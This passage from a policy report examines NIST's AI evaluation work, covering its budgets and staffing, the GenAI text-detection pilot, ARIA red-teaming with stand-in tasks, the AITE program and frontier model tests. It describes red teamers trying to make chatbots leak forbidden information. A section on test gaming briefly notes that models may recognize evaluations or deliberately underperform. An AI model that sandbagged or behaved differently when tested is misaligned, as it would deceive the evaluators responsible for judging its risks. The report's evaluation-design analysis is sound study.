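- write a similar supplement to its guide to secure software development, covering generative AI and "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for powerful general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security
- launch an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI can do, especially where it could cause harm, as in cybersecurity and biosecurity
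- write guidelines that help developers red-team their models.

NIST had to coordinate this work with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, according to a chart by the law firm Brownstein. None of the four tasks required NIST to test a frontier model itself. Three were writing assignments, and for the fourth, the benchmark work, NIST only had to launch it by the deadline. The Commerce Department set up the institute within NIST that November to help with its duties under the order, and testing became part of the institute's job.

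NIST was well prepared to write guidelines. In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, Tabassi (2023) told two House subcommittees twelve days before the order that about 1,000 volunteers were already helping NIST draft guidelines on generative AI. According to Inside Global Tech (2024), the White House emphasized that the Commerce Department had met the deadline. NIST (2025) lists final reports on generative AI, secure software and AI standards, but only a first draft on the misuse of dual-use models.

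Some wanted the institute to have a broader focus than hacking and biology. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) also asked it to lead in measuring AI's effects on people and society, with a focus on marginalized communities. That work would have suited NIST's existing staff better, because ITL already had social scientists and had measured demographic differences in face recognition.

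### What reviewers thought of NIST's testers

Two years before the order, a panel of outside experts assessed ITL's testing division for the National Academies' *An Assessment of Selected Divisions of the Information Technology Laboratory* (2021). The panel called the division's search and face recognition evaluations the best in the world. It also said the speech and translation group's excellent reputation for statistical rigor had led other agencies to request much of its work.

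The panel worried most that the staff were "spread thin". The division already got more requests than it could accept. The panel thought the division could help with tests of people and AI systems working together, an open problem that needed several groups' expertise, but doubted that the staff had time. It also found that the division had outstanding projects but no specific objectives for judging its success.

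The division's reports served researchers well but were so technical that members of Congress and other policymakers often misinterpreted them. Such mistakes are a bigger problem in frontier testing, where officials may have to act on a result within weeks.

Tabassi testified in 2023 that NIST's staff included some of the top AI experts in the world, but that NIST had limited resources and was doing only a small part of the research needed to test trustworthy AI. Her examples of NIST's evaluations were in biometrics, computer vision and information retrieval. She also described Dioptra, NIST's software for trying out attacks and defenses on machine learning models, but neither Dioptra nor the evaluations she cited tested a general-purpose language model.

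### Who paid for the testing

A National Academies panel reported that a "large percentage" of the testing division's money came from other agencies. The panel saw this as an opportunity but also a risk, because NIST can't safely hire permanent staff with money that a sponsor may withdraw. The outside funding probably also made staff hard to reassign. If the FBI or IARPA had paid for a test, NIST could not simply move the people running it to work on frontier models.

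NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows how many people it employed on AI with its own money, starting with 2025. These figures include the institute as well as AI research elsewhere in NIST:

| Fiscal year | NIST's laboratory research | AI research | AI positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $857 million | $51 million | 81 |
| 2026 | $844 million | $56 million | 93 |
| 2027 (requested) | $729 million | $73 million | 127 |

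The laboratory research budget was also $857 million in fiscal year 2024, which began before the order and ended after it. Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) puts NIST's total budget at $1.16 billion in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026, but $663 million of the 2026 total was for outside projects that members of Congress had chosen. The White House had requested only $831.9 million in total for 2026, according to NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

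Congress gave the institute very little money. In March 2024, more than four months after the order, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced up to $10 million to establish it. For 2026 Congress again allowed up to $10 million, alongside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, according to Federal Budget IQ. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the institute's actual 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the yearly $10 million is about one-eighth of the British counterpart's budget.

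Estimates of what the institute needs are much higher. The Institute for Progress estimates that the institute could do a minimal version of its current job for $26 million a year and the whole job for $84 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an expanded institute at $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set it up. Both groups are arguing for a bigger institute, so their figures may be too high. But the Trump administration's request for 2027 was $27 million, nearly three times what Congress had appropriated for 2026.

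Members of Congress praised NIST more readily than they funded it. In January 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) that lawmakers widely agreed NIST was uniquely qualified to lead the government's AI work, but warned that it could not carry out its new duties without more money. In April 2026 a group of House members (2026) urged appropriators to prioritize NIST, including its AI testing. That June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish the institute in law, with $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said that was too little and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure.

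Money was not always what held NIST back, though. In 2025 it committed only $38 million of its $51 million for AI, and its 81 AI positions amounted to 67 full-time equivalents of work. The uncommitted $13 million was more than the AI Safety Institute's appropriation for a year. NIST's leaders can also move some money between programs, and the Institute for Progress estimates that about 70% of the laboratory research account is flexible. Moving 2% of that account in 2026 would have freed about $17 million, although the money would have come from other programs.

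### Buildings and computers

NIST's buildings were in poor condition when the order arrived. A report described in Nextgov's *NIST Facilities ‘Well Overdue’ for Modernization, Report Says* (2023) found that technical staff spent so much time on repairs that their productivity fell by 10% to 40%. Some scientists were controlling the air in their laboratories with duct tape, cardboard and humidifiers from a hardware store. A year later, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people, including current and former employees, and reported black mold, leaks, repeated blackouts and unreliable internet.

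This was worse for physicists than for people who test software, but a blackout can also ruin a long computer run. Congress raised NIST's budget for repairs and maintenance from $88 million in 2025 to $128 million in 2026.

In 2021 the testing division had high-performance computers in its biometrics laboratory, and the National Academies advised it to plan ahead for computing if it wanted to run more continuous tests. Testing frontier models takes far more computing power, but computing makes up only roughly $6 million of the Institute for Progress's $84 million budget, by its formula. Most of the rest would pay for people. The Federation of American Scientists' plan would cost more to set up, partly because it includes dedicated high-security computing facilities.

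### Salaries and hiring

The National Academies warned in 2021 that government salaries were not competitive and that all of ITL would have trouble hiring. They suggested that NIST attract people by offering flexible work, continuing education and the chance to benefit society, and that it recruit through internships and visiting positions.

In its 2027 request, NIST asked for 34 new positions, including five AI research scientists, five AI evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive hacking. It planned to pay the scientists $143,913 or $169,279, depending on grade. The Institute for Progress assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and thinks senior researchers would need more. None of the 34 job titles is for a biologist. The Institute for Progress expects NIST to develop biological and chemical tests with agencies that already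 have experts in those fields.

NIST can, however, pay some senior scientists above the normal ceiling and borrow people from other agencies or through temporary assignments. The U.S. Code also has a section on NIST's hiring of "critical technical experts". The 2026 House bill would cap how many of these experts NIST could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too.

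The recruits with the newest skills also had the least job security. When the Trump administration threatened layoffs at NIST in February 2025, most of the institute's staff were still on probation, which typically covers the first year of a federal job, according to Fortune (2025).

### Looking for help outside

NIST began looking for outside research partners within weeks of the order. In mid-December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee sent it a letter about planned research grants for the institute. VentureBeat, citing Politico, reports that they criticized NIST for a lack of transparency and for not announcing a competition. Their concern centered on a possible grant to RAND. The members were objecting to how NIST chose its partners, which does not show that NIST could have managed without them.

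The institute's first leaders came from several places. In February 2024 the Commerce Department named Elizabeth Kelly as director and Tabassi, who had led the work on the risk framework, as chief technology officer. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* added five more people on April 16:

| Person | Role | Background |
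|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | OpenAI and the Alignment Research Center |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | University of Southern California, earlier DARPA and IARPA |
| Mara Campbell | Acting chief operating officer | Another Commerce Department agency |
| Rob Reich | Senior advisor | Stanford University |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | The White House, earlier NIST |

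NIST could have hired four of these five even if it had ruled out candidates from AI companies and AI safety organizations. Christiano was the exception, and his job was the closest to frontier testing. He was to design and conduct tests of frontier models, mainly for capabilities that could threaten national security. At OpenAI he had run a team on language model alignment, the work of making models do what people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, where he launched one of the leading efforts to test frontier models independently of the companies that built them. That effort became METR. The Commerce Department described no comparable experience for the other four.

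### The reported staff revolt

A month before the announcement, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. They reportedly feared for the institute's objectivity because of his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that the long-term future should be a priority. One source also said the department had rushed him through the hiring process without telling anyone.

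The evidence for a staff revolt is thin. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous people "with direct knowledge of the situation" and did not say whether they worked at NIST. It did not name the staff who had threatened to resign or say how many there were. Some staff probably did object, but the account doesn't show how many, or whether they doubted Christiano's skill.

The concern about objectivity was still reasonable at a laboratory that depends on its neutrality. Critics of effective altruism thought its focus on human extinction drew attention away from measurable problems such as bias. But Christiano's job was narrower than that dispute, since a test of whether a model can break into a network is useful whatever the tester thinks about extinction.

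Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the order's tasks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and argued that the order's tight deadlines required fast hiring. But he understood the scientists' worry, because NIST was used to methodical measurement and was now trying to evaluate hypothetical risks. He thought it would be a shame if the appointment drove away NIST's best scientists.

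Kaushik was right about Christiano's expertise in testing but perhaps overstated his knowledge of weapons. Christiano knew how to find out what a model can do, which NIST's staff had rarely done. But his degrees are in mathematics and computer science, and he would still have needed biologists and chemists to judge which of a model's answers were dangerous.

### Shortages that money could not fix

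More money in 2023 would have bought computing time and freed some of NIST's testers from sponsored work, but it would not have given them experience with elicitation. NIST could have hired people with that experience, though there were few of them and AI companies could pay them much more.

The institute's lack of authority and its later upheaval were separate problems that no NIST employee, however well trained, could have solved. Congress had not established the institute by law, and developers gave it access voluntarily. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's revoked order, according to the Federal Register (2025). In April 2026 the institute's new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. By November, ABC News reports, NIST's head was also the institute's acting director, and officials had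 asked its staff to report informally to the White House.

The Commerce Department announced Christiano's appointment 169 days after the order, which left 101 days before the July deadline. Even NIST's experienced face recognition testers had needed about a year for their 2024 video test. A June 2026 order set an even shorter deadline, giving NIST and several other agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Defense One (2026). The same order relied on the U.S. Tech Force, a federal recruiting program, to hire cybersecurity experts faster. The program had started in December 2025 and had brought in 10 people by late May.

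If NIST had hired nobody in 2023, it would have had to move testers off work that sponsors had paid for and teach those testers elicitation in less than nine months. Its managers could have arranged the transfers with enough money and support from their superiors. Teaching elicitation would have been harder, because hardly anyone at NIST could teach it.

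## NIST's own tests of generative models

In 2024 ITL began testing generative models itself, mostly with existing staff and methods adapted from its older programs. These tests are the best available evidence of what NIST would have done without the outside recruits. The evidence is imperfect because the institute had already taken on testing for the most dangerous capabilities, so ITL had little reason to test for them too.

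Several contributors were veterans of NIST's language tests. Mark Przybocki and Kay Peterson, who had worked on the translation metric contests, contributed to the first program, GenAI. Jonathan Fiscus, who developed the ROVER voting method for speech recognizers, and Craig Greenberg, who had worked on the speaker recognition tests, contributed to the second, ARIA.

### Spotting AI-written summaries

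NIST launched the GenAI pilot in April 2024, and *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reported the results 14 months later. Teams could enter a generator, a detector or both. A generator received a topic and about 25 news articles and had to write a summary of up to 250 words that would pass as human-written. A detector received only the summaries, mixed with human-written ones, and scored each from 0 (human) to 1 (AI).

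The articles came from the website of the Document Understanding Conference, NIST's old summarization series, and the task has much the same form as the conference's. Each topic also had summaries by four people. NIST probably took these from the conference too, in which case they are older than ChatGPT and certainly written by humans. But a detector might then succeed by recognizing the style of NIST's assessors in the 2000s, which would not help a teacher check student essays.

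NIST's staff produced the first AI summaries with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. In later rounds they added the generator teams' summaries, so each side could respond to the other. Of 172 registered entities, few took part:

| Detector round | AI summaries added | Detector teams | Detector submissions | AI summaries in test | Human summaries in test | Detectors' win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
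| 1 | NIST's own | 11 | 50 | 64 | 40 | 52% |
| 2 | 27 submissions from 6 teams, and more of NIST's | 8 | 137 | 430 | 100 | 56% |
| 3 | 21 submissions from 3 teams, and more of NIST's | 6, plus NIST | 161 | 1,503 | 180 | 76% |

The win rates are from Lee and Iyer (2025), in *NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results*, and they combine two measures. One is the AUC, the ranking score from TrojAI, applied here to AI and human summaries. The other is the Brier score, an average penalty for being far from the truth. If a detector gives a summary a score of p, the penalty is

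(1 − p)² if an AI wrote the summary, and p² if a person did

The penalty is 0.01 for an AI summary scored 0.9 and 0.49 for one scored 0.3. NIST averaged the penalties separately for AI and human summaries. A detector beat a generator if its AUC was above 0.5 and its average penalty on the AI summaries was below 0.25.

This rule leaves out the penalty on human summaries. A detector that scored every AI summary 0.99 and every human one 0.98 would win every match, but anyone using a 0.5 threshold would accuse every human writer of using AI. NIST also reported the human penalties, and Iyer and colleagues warn about such false accusations.

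The detectors' results varied widely. In the first round, the best detector separated GPT-4's summaries from the human ones perfectly, with a penalty of 0.000 on the AI summaries and 0.051 on the human ones. Another gave almost everything a score near zero, so its penalty on GPT-3.5's summaries was the maximum, 1. In the third round, a company's only entry had an AUC of 0.997 against at least 26 of the 50 sets of AI summaries. Its penalty on human summaries was 0.006, equivalent to about one completely confident mistake in 180. Another detector had an AUC of 0.008 against one generator, which means it ranked nearly every pair of human and AI summaries in the wrong order. Reversing its scores would have made it almost perfect against that generator.

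Iyer and colleagues saw the results as a sign that detectors had generally improved over the three rounds, but noted that the test sets differed. There are other reasons to doubt the size of the improvement. Five of the 11 outside teams had dropped out by the last round, and a single team made 92 of that round's 161 submissions. The last test set also reused all the summaries from the earlier sets, which supplied 100 of its 180 human summaries. Teams never saw the right answers, but they saw their scores after each submission, so they could have tuned their detectors to the repeated summaries.

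When Lee and Iyer presented the results at a workshop, they gave only descriptive statistics, without uncertainties, and warned that the results might not carry over to real use. Some submissions did not appear to be "real", such as one that scored every summary 1. Lee and Iyer also said the study would benefit from more frontier developers taking part. The test covered only summaries and assumed that each was written entirely by a human or entirely by an AI, although many people now write with an AI's help.

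It also did not measure the quality of the AI summaries. Iyer and colleagues listed automatic quality measures they intended to use, including BLEU, but reported only detection results. A generator could therefore do well with a summary that sounded human but left out the main point. NIST had paid people to judge whether summaries covered the main point in its old summarization tests.

NIST's work with GPT-3.5 was far from elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance out of a model. For 18 of the 45 topics, the articles were too long for GPT-3.5 to read at once, so NIST left those topics out. An engineer doing elicitation could have had the model summarize the articles in batches and then combine the results. Skipping the topics was reasonable for a baseline, but in a hacking test the same choice would have made the model look weaker than it was.

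The pilot also involved a lot of paperwork. Generator teams signed one agreement to use NIST's data and another to hand over their own. NIST's staff could only create test data with outside software that was on NIST's approved list or whose terms of service and security had been reviewed. They have since written internal guidance to speed this up, which matters for anyone who hopes to test a new model within weeks of getting it.

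In October 2026, NIST scheduled new rounds for text and for watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-made images. Image and audio tests are to follow. The program now has a category for "prompters", teams that compete at writing instructions for language models. This category is NIST's most direct test of an elicitation skill so far, but outside teams again supply the skill and NIST scores it.

### Television spoilers as a stand-in for dangerous secrets

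ARIA, short for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, tests complete applications and how people use them. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (May 2024) sets out three levels of testing. In model testing, an engineer runs a fixed script. In red teaming, people try to make the application misbehave. In field testing, people use it as they normally would.

The pilot covered seven applications from five organizations, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Each application had to handle one or more of three everyday tasks, which stood in for more serious risks. The instructions NIST (2025) gave its red teamers explain the parallels:

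| Task | What red teamers tried to get | What it stood in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Plot twists or endings the user did not want to know | Release of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Recipes that broke the user's dietary restrictions | Risks of personalization, such as harmful bias |
| Pathfinder | False travel information, such as a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu | Confidently stated falsehoods |

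NIST counted it as a failure when an application gave out forbidden information or withheld permitted information, much as its speaker tests counted both misses and false alarms. In one script, a user asks about the sitcom *Friends* but wants no spoilers beyond a certain episode in season 4. The next two questions are about Chandler's and Monica's love interests, so the application has to remember the limit and still give useful answers.

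Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues. Even these everyday tasks were hard to judge. When annotators considered whether an application had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times (15%). Violations made up 29% of the yes-or-no answers, but only 18% in a smaller set of calibrated judgments. Judging whether a chatbot had given away part of a dangerous laboratory protocol would be much harder, and the annotators would need to be biologists.

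The stand-ins let volunteers attack an application without learning anything dangerous, and NIST needs no classified information to use them. But they are weak evidence about the risks they represent. Developers train their models specifically to refuse questions about weapons, so a model that reveals a plot spoiler may still refuse to explain how to culture a pathogen, and a model that withholds the spoiler may give the explanation. The spoiler test also measures whether an application withholds information that its model already has. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, evaluators must first determine whether the model has dangerous information or can derive it.

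Some of ARIA's red teamers came through Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes public tests of AI. A participant's web page at Williams College, *Red Teaming*, describes an online round that ran until October 9, 2024. Some participants would then go on to an event at CAMLIS, a cybersecurity conference. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the CAMLIS event, held from October 24 to 26. It does not name Humane Intelligence's partner in the US government, which was probably NIST. Participants at the event looked for weaknesses in several AI models and tested NIST's Generative AI Profile as a guide to the risks.

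### Following one score up a measurement tree

ARIA's pilot produced questionnaire answers, annotations and scripted results, which are not easily combined into one number. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a paper by NIST staff, combines them in a measurement tree. The individual answers are the leaves. Each node above them summarizes the nodes directly below it by a rule the designers choose, such as the mean or the maximum, and the top node gives a single score. Anyone who doubts that score can trace it back through the nodes to the leaves.

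In the pilot, every answer became a number from 0 to 10, with higher numbers for greater risk. The top score measured the risk that an application was not valid and reliable, one of the seven characteristics in NIST's risk framework. For a travel planner built on a company's proprietary model, one score made its way up like this:

1. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked. Together these answers gave a score of 1.98.
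2. The same people rated how irrelevant the planner's answers were, which gave 2.50. The mean of 1.98 and 2.50 is 2.24, the score for red teamers' perceptions.
3. Annotators who read the red-teaming dialogues were harsher and gave 3.52. The mean of 2.24 and 3.52 is 2.88, the score for red teaming.
4. Model testing scored 0.72 and field testing 2.36. At the top, the rule is to take the maximum, so the planner's overall score is 2.88.

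The tree makes the designers' choices visible, and some are questionable. The red teamers' own count of successful attacks makes up a quarter of the red-teaming score. The annotators' finding on whether the planner broke its rules makes up only a sixteenth, because it is one of eight items in their half of the score. Few testers would deliberately give the attackers' reports four times the weight of an independent reading of the same dialogues.

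How answers are grouped also affects the top score, even when the answers stay the same. Suppose a tree has four answers, 1, 3, 2 and 2, and takes the mean at every node. If the first two answers form one group and the last two another, the top score is 2. If the first answer forms one group and the other three another, the top score is 1.67.

Taking the maximum at the top makes sense for safety, because good results in ordinary use should not cancel out a serious failure under attack. But the maximum is also more likely to come from the noisiest test. A meal planner built on an open-source model got the worst overall score, 6.30, which came from model testing. It scored only 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing, so the mean of the three would have been 4.16. NIST's script for that task had eight prompts, and Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the high scores came from small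 samples.

The "low-value information" item seems to have measured how the annotators used the scale rather than the applications themselves. Three applications doing different tasks scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 on it in field testing, and all three scored 4.69 in red teaming. The applications may have been equally long-winded, but that is less likely.

Greenberg and colleagues got their answers on how users saw the applications from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. They gave no uncertainties and said the trees should not be used to rank models yet. Even with good uncertainties, the trees would often give no ranking, because they define one tree as at or below another only if it is at or below the other at every node.

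In frontier testing, a tree could show a hacking score, an expert's opinion and the result of an uplift study together, whereas a single average would hide them. The tree would not establish how much weight officials should give each.

NIST has since turned this work into guidance. On August 7, it released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and it took comments until October 6. The name combines the initials of test, evaluation, verification and validation with "athlon", as in decathlon. The draft covers many kinds of AI, including agents, and gives four stages for an organization to follow in designing its own assessment. Each assessment is made up of "events" that produce data on whatever the organization wants to measure. In September, NIST released the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* (2026), which explains how to run an ARIA-style test. Both documents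 help an organization plan a test, but it still has to find people to write the tasks and elicit the model's best performance.

### A sequestered test for vision-language models

The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), the program for vision-language models that NIST launched in July 2026, is closer to the face recognition tests. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported the launch. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, it began with three tasks in which a model receives an image and a written question and answers in text:

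| Task | Why it matters | Trials | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Experts tune these tiny electronic devices slowly and partly by trial and error | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Human genome variants | Sequencing methods and clinical tests need carefully checked reference data | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety events | People can't watch large numbers of live camera feeds | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

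The last metric comes from NIST's speaker tests. The large number of trials is a strength because it keeps the margin of error small. If a model gets 5% of the genome questions wrong, the 95% margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points, assuming the questions are independent. A hacking test with 25 simulated networks had a margin of about 19 points. But NIST can collect thousands of images far more cheaply than experts can build thousands of networks.

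The program started with results for one open-source model from fall 2025, which NIST listed only as "Example Model 1". Testing of submitted models was due to begin in August, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*.

NIST (2026) plans to expand the program in four phases to hundreds of tasks and to include leading models from companies and universities. Outside organizations can contribute a task and secret data, and in return they learn how the top models perform on that task. A hospital or a police department could do this without publishing its records. In the first phase, NIST will accept only a "very limited number" of further tests and models. The timing of later phases depends on NIST's capacity and on how many organizations join.

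This is a sensible way to apply what NIST already knew, and the arrangement with data providers could also help test for dangerous capabilities. An agency that knows about weapons could supply the questions while NIST ran the test. But the first three tasks measure useful skills with definite answers, and none requires a model to act as an agent.

### Can a model learn the test?

People often object that a language model can learn any fixed test. Keeping the test data secret solves only part of this problem, because a model can learn a test in several ways.

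The simplest way to game a test is to memorize the answers, and AITE's sequestered data are meant to prevent that. ARIA's scripts are now public, so a developer could train an application on all 16 prompts. NIST would need new prompts for another round.

Keeping questions secret is harder when the developer won't hand over its model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), published by Google DeepMind in August 2026, describes a trial of one possible solution, which is to test proprietary models inside cryptographically secure environments. In a double-blind design, the developer does not see the questions and the tester does not see the model's weights. If this works at scale, NIST could test closed models much as it tests face recognition software, without asking developers to trust it with their weights.

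Developers can also learn from their scores. A team that submits dozens of versions and keeps the best will gradually fit its system to the test set without seeing the answers, as may have happened in GenAI. Experience with MNIST's handwritten digits suggests that this usually inflates scores modestly and changes the ranking little. NIST can reduce the inflation by limiting submissions or keeping a second secret test set, as it did in TrojAI.

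Keeping the test questions secret is much less effective against a developer who trains on the same type of question. The AITE plans describe the tasks, so a company could make its own pictures of quantum dots and train a model on them. That would be legitimate and might help quantum physicists, but the score would then measure the model's skill at this task and be weak evidence of its ability to read other scientific images. NIST tells readers not to expect similar results on new data and tasks, at least until the program has many more of them.

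Greenberg and colleagues think measurement trees may reduce both contamination and gaming, partly because the trees are transparent and partly because they use people's direct experience. The second reason is stronger, because nineteen people planning their own trips will ask questions no developer could have prepared for. A transparent formula also shows developers which items carry the most weight, which could help them game the test.

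Keeping questions secret also doesn't stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested and behaving differently. ARIA's field tests offer some protection because they look more like ordinary use. A simulated company network with a secret file on it doesn't look like ordinary use, even if NIST keeps the test secret.

Sequestered data mainly guard against scores that are too high, which is the right concern when a company wants to top a leaderboard. But in a dangerous-capability evaluation, a high score counts against the developer, so few companies would train a model on the answers. The greater danger is a score that is too low, because the testers elicited the model's abilities poorly or the model deliberately underperformed. Secrecy is more useful for testing safeguards, since a developer could train a model to refuse the exact questions on a known list but still answer similar ones.

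### Why ITL's tests stayed small

By mid-2026, ITL had tested seven chatbots, one vision-language model and detectors of AI-written summaries. Lack of skill partly explains this short list. None of the three programs required NIST's staff to elicit a model's best performance, and the little prompting they did themselves was basic. But the staff had chosen tests that didn't need elicitation, so the programs can't show how quickly the staff would have learned it.

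The staff adapted well in other respects. They wrote a new scoring system for GenAI, ran studies with human participants and found a way to combine results that have no common unit. They were also more cautious about statistics than many AI benchmark developers, although in both pilots they warned that uncertainties were missing instead of reporting them.

The 2023 order asked NIST for benchmarks in cybersecurity and biosecurity, so ITL's mandate allowed it to work on dangerous capabilities. But the order gave ITL no power to make developers take part. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Przybocki described ARIA as a balance between general tests and ones tailored to a particular use. ARIA does not certify products, so a developer loses little by not taking part. Unlike face recognition vendors, OpenAI and Google did not need a good NIST ranking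 to attract customers.

Funding probably limited the size of the tests more than it limited their subject. Seven annotators and 19 field testers are few, and the AITE road map repeatedly makes its plans conditional on capacity. But the budget can't explain everything, because NIST did not commit all of its AI money in 2025.

ITL's division of labor with the institute best explains its choice of subjects. According to NIST, the institute had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024 and planned to give them feedback on the safety of their models. Because the institute, also part of NIST, was already testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities, ITL could reasonably study synthetic text, everyday chatbots and scientific images. Its choice is therefore only weak evidence that its staff could not have handled harder subjects.

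That explanation does not account for how long the tests took. GenAI took 14 months from launch to report, and ARIA took 18 months from plan to report. By the time NIST published the GenAI results, the two models its staff had used were more than two years old. Later rounds might be faster, as they were in face recognition, but a developer planning to release a model in six weeks would have needed an answer from the pilot.

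## Frontier model testing at the institute, 2024 to 2026

The institute worked to shorter deadlines than ITL. Its first published tests covered models that Anthropic and OpenAI were about to release, and by July 2026 it could help assess a new Chinese model's hacking ability within a week.

### Joint tests with the British institute

In fall 2024 the institute, then called US AISI, and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic released the model on October 22, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their technical report four weeks later. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reported that the two institutes had run "separate but complementary tests" of the model's biology, hacking and software development capabilities and of its safeguards.

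In the biology tests, the model could use bioinformatics software, as a working scientist would. The US team tested the safeguards by having a second language model grade the answers, and documented how it had developed that grader. According to *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a commentary by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, the results in both areas revealed significant shortcomings.

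The two institutes then tested OpenAI's o1, which came out on December 5. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and the British team again used its own methods. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) confirmed that both institutes had tested "a version" of the model but left out their results. If OpenAI changed the model after the tests, the results may not fully apply to the version customers got.

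Until then, nobody at NIST had tested a frontier model before its release. The institute had recruited people who knew how to do it, but it also needed the developers' permission.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

The institute can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. In April 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields (CAISI, 2026). It ran the model on cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommended. To check its setup, it also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one of the benchmarks.

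For tasks with many steps, the institute used a ready-made agent from Inspect, the UK institute's free testing platform. The agent lets a model alternate between reasoning and using tools. The institute let a model process at most a million weighted tokens (words or pieces of words) on two of the tests and 500,000 on a third.

| Test | Made by | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
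|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | The institute, from Arizona State University's puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | OpenAI | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | The institute | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science problems (FrontierScience) | OpenAI | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | New York University | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
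| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | ARC Prize Foundation | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | The institute, from a practice contest | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | The institute, from a student contest | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | The institute, from a Stanford contest | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

All four models score at least 90% on the mathematics tests, so their scores there differ little. The gaps are much larger on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks are not public. Developers may have trained on the public tests, accidentally or not, which could explain the difference. But V4 also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public, so this can't be the whole explanation. The institute ran only some of those puzzles and estimated V4's results on the rest with a statistical model.

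That model comes from item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. Each AI model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Because the formula accounts for task difficulty, it can compare models that attempted different tasks. The institute rescaled the ability scores so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999, V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749. The 95% margins of error were 46 points for GPT-5.4 mini and about 28 for the others.

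GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above V4, so its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4's. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4's 51-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini may be due to chance, because the margin of error on that difference is about 54 points if the two errors are independent.

V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so the institute estimated V4's lag at eight months. DeepSeek's own results had suggested two months. The institute chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, which protects against picking the ones where V4 did worst.

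A single ability score still hides variation across benchmarks and fields. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, mostly by narrow margins, but its overall score was 199 points lower. The institute weighted the five fields equally, and a reader who cared mostly about mathematics would see hardly any lag. Researchers are also still debating the method. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) cites a paper from the same year by Jiang, Kwon and colleagues whose title is a question about whether IRT can be trusted for AI evaluation.

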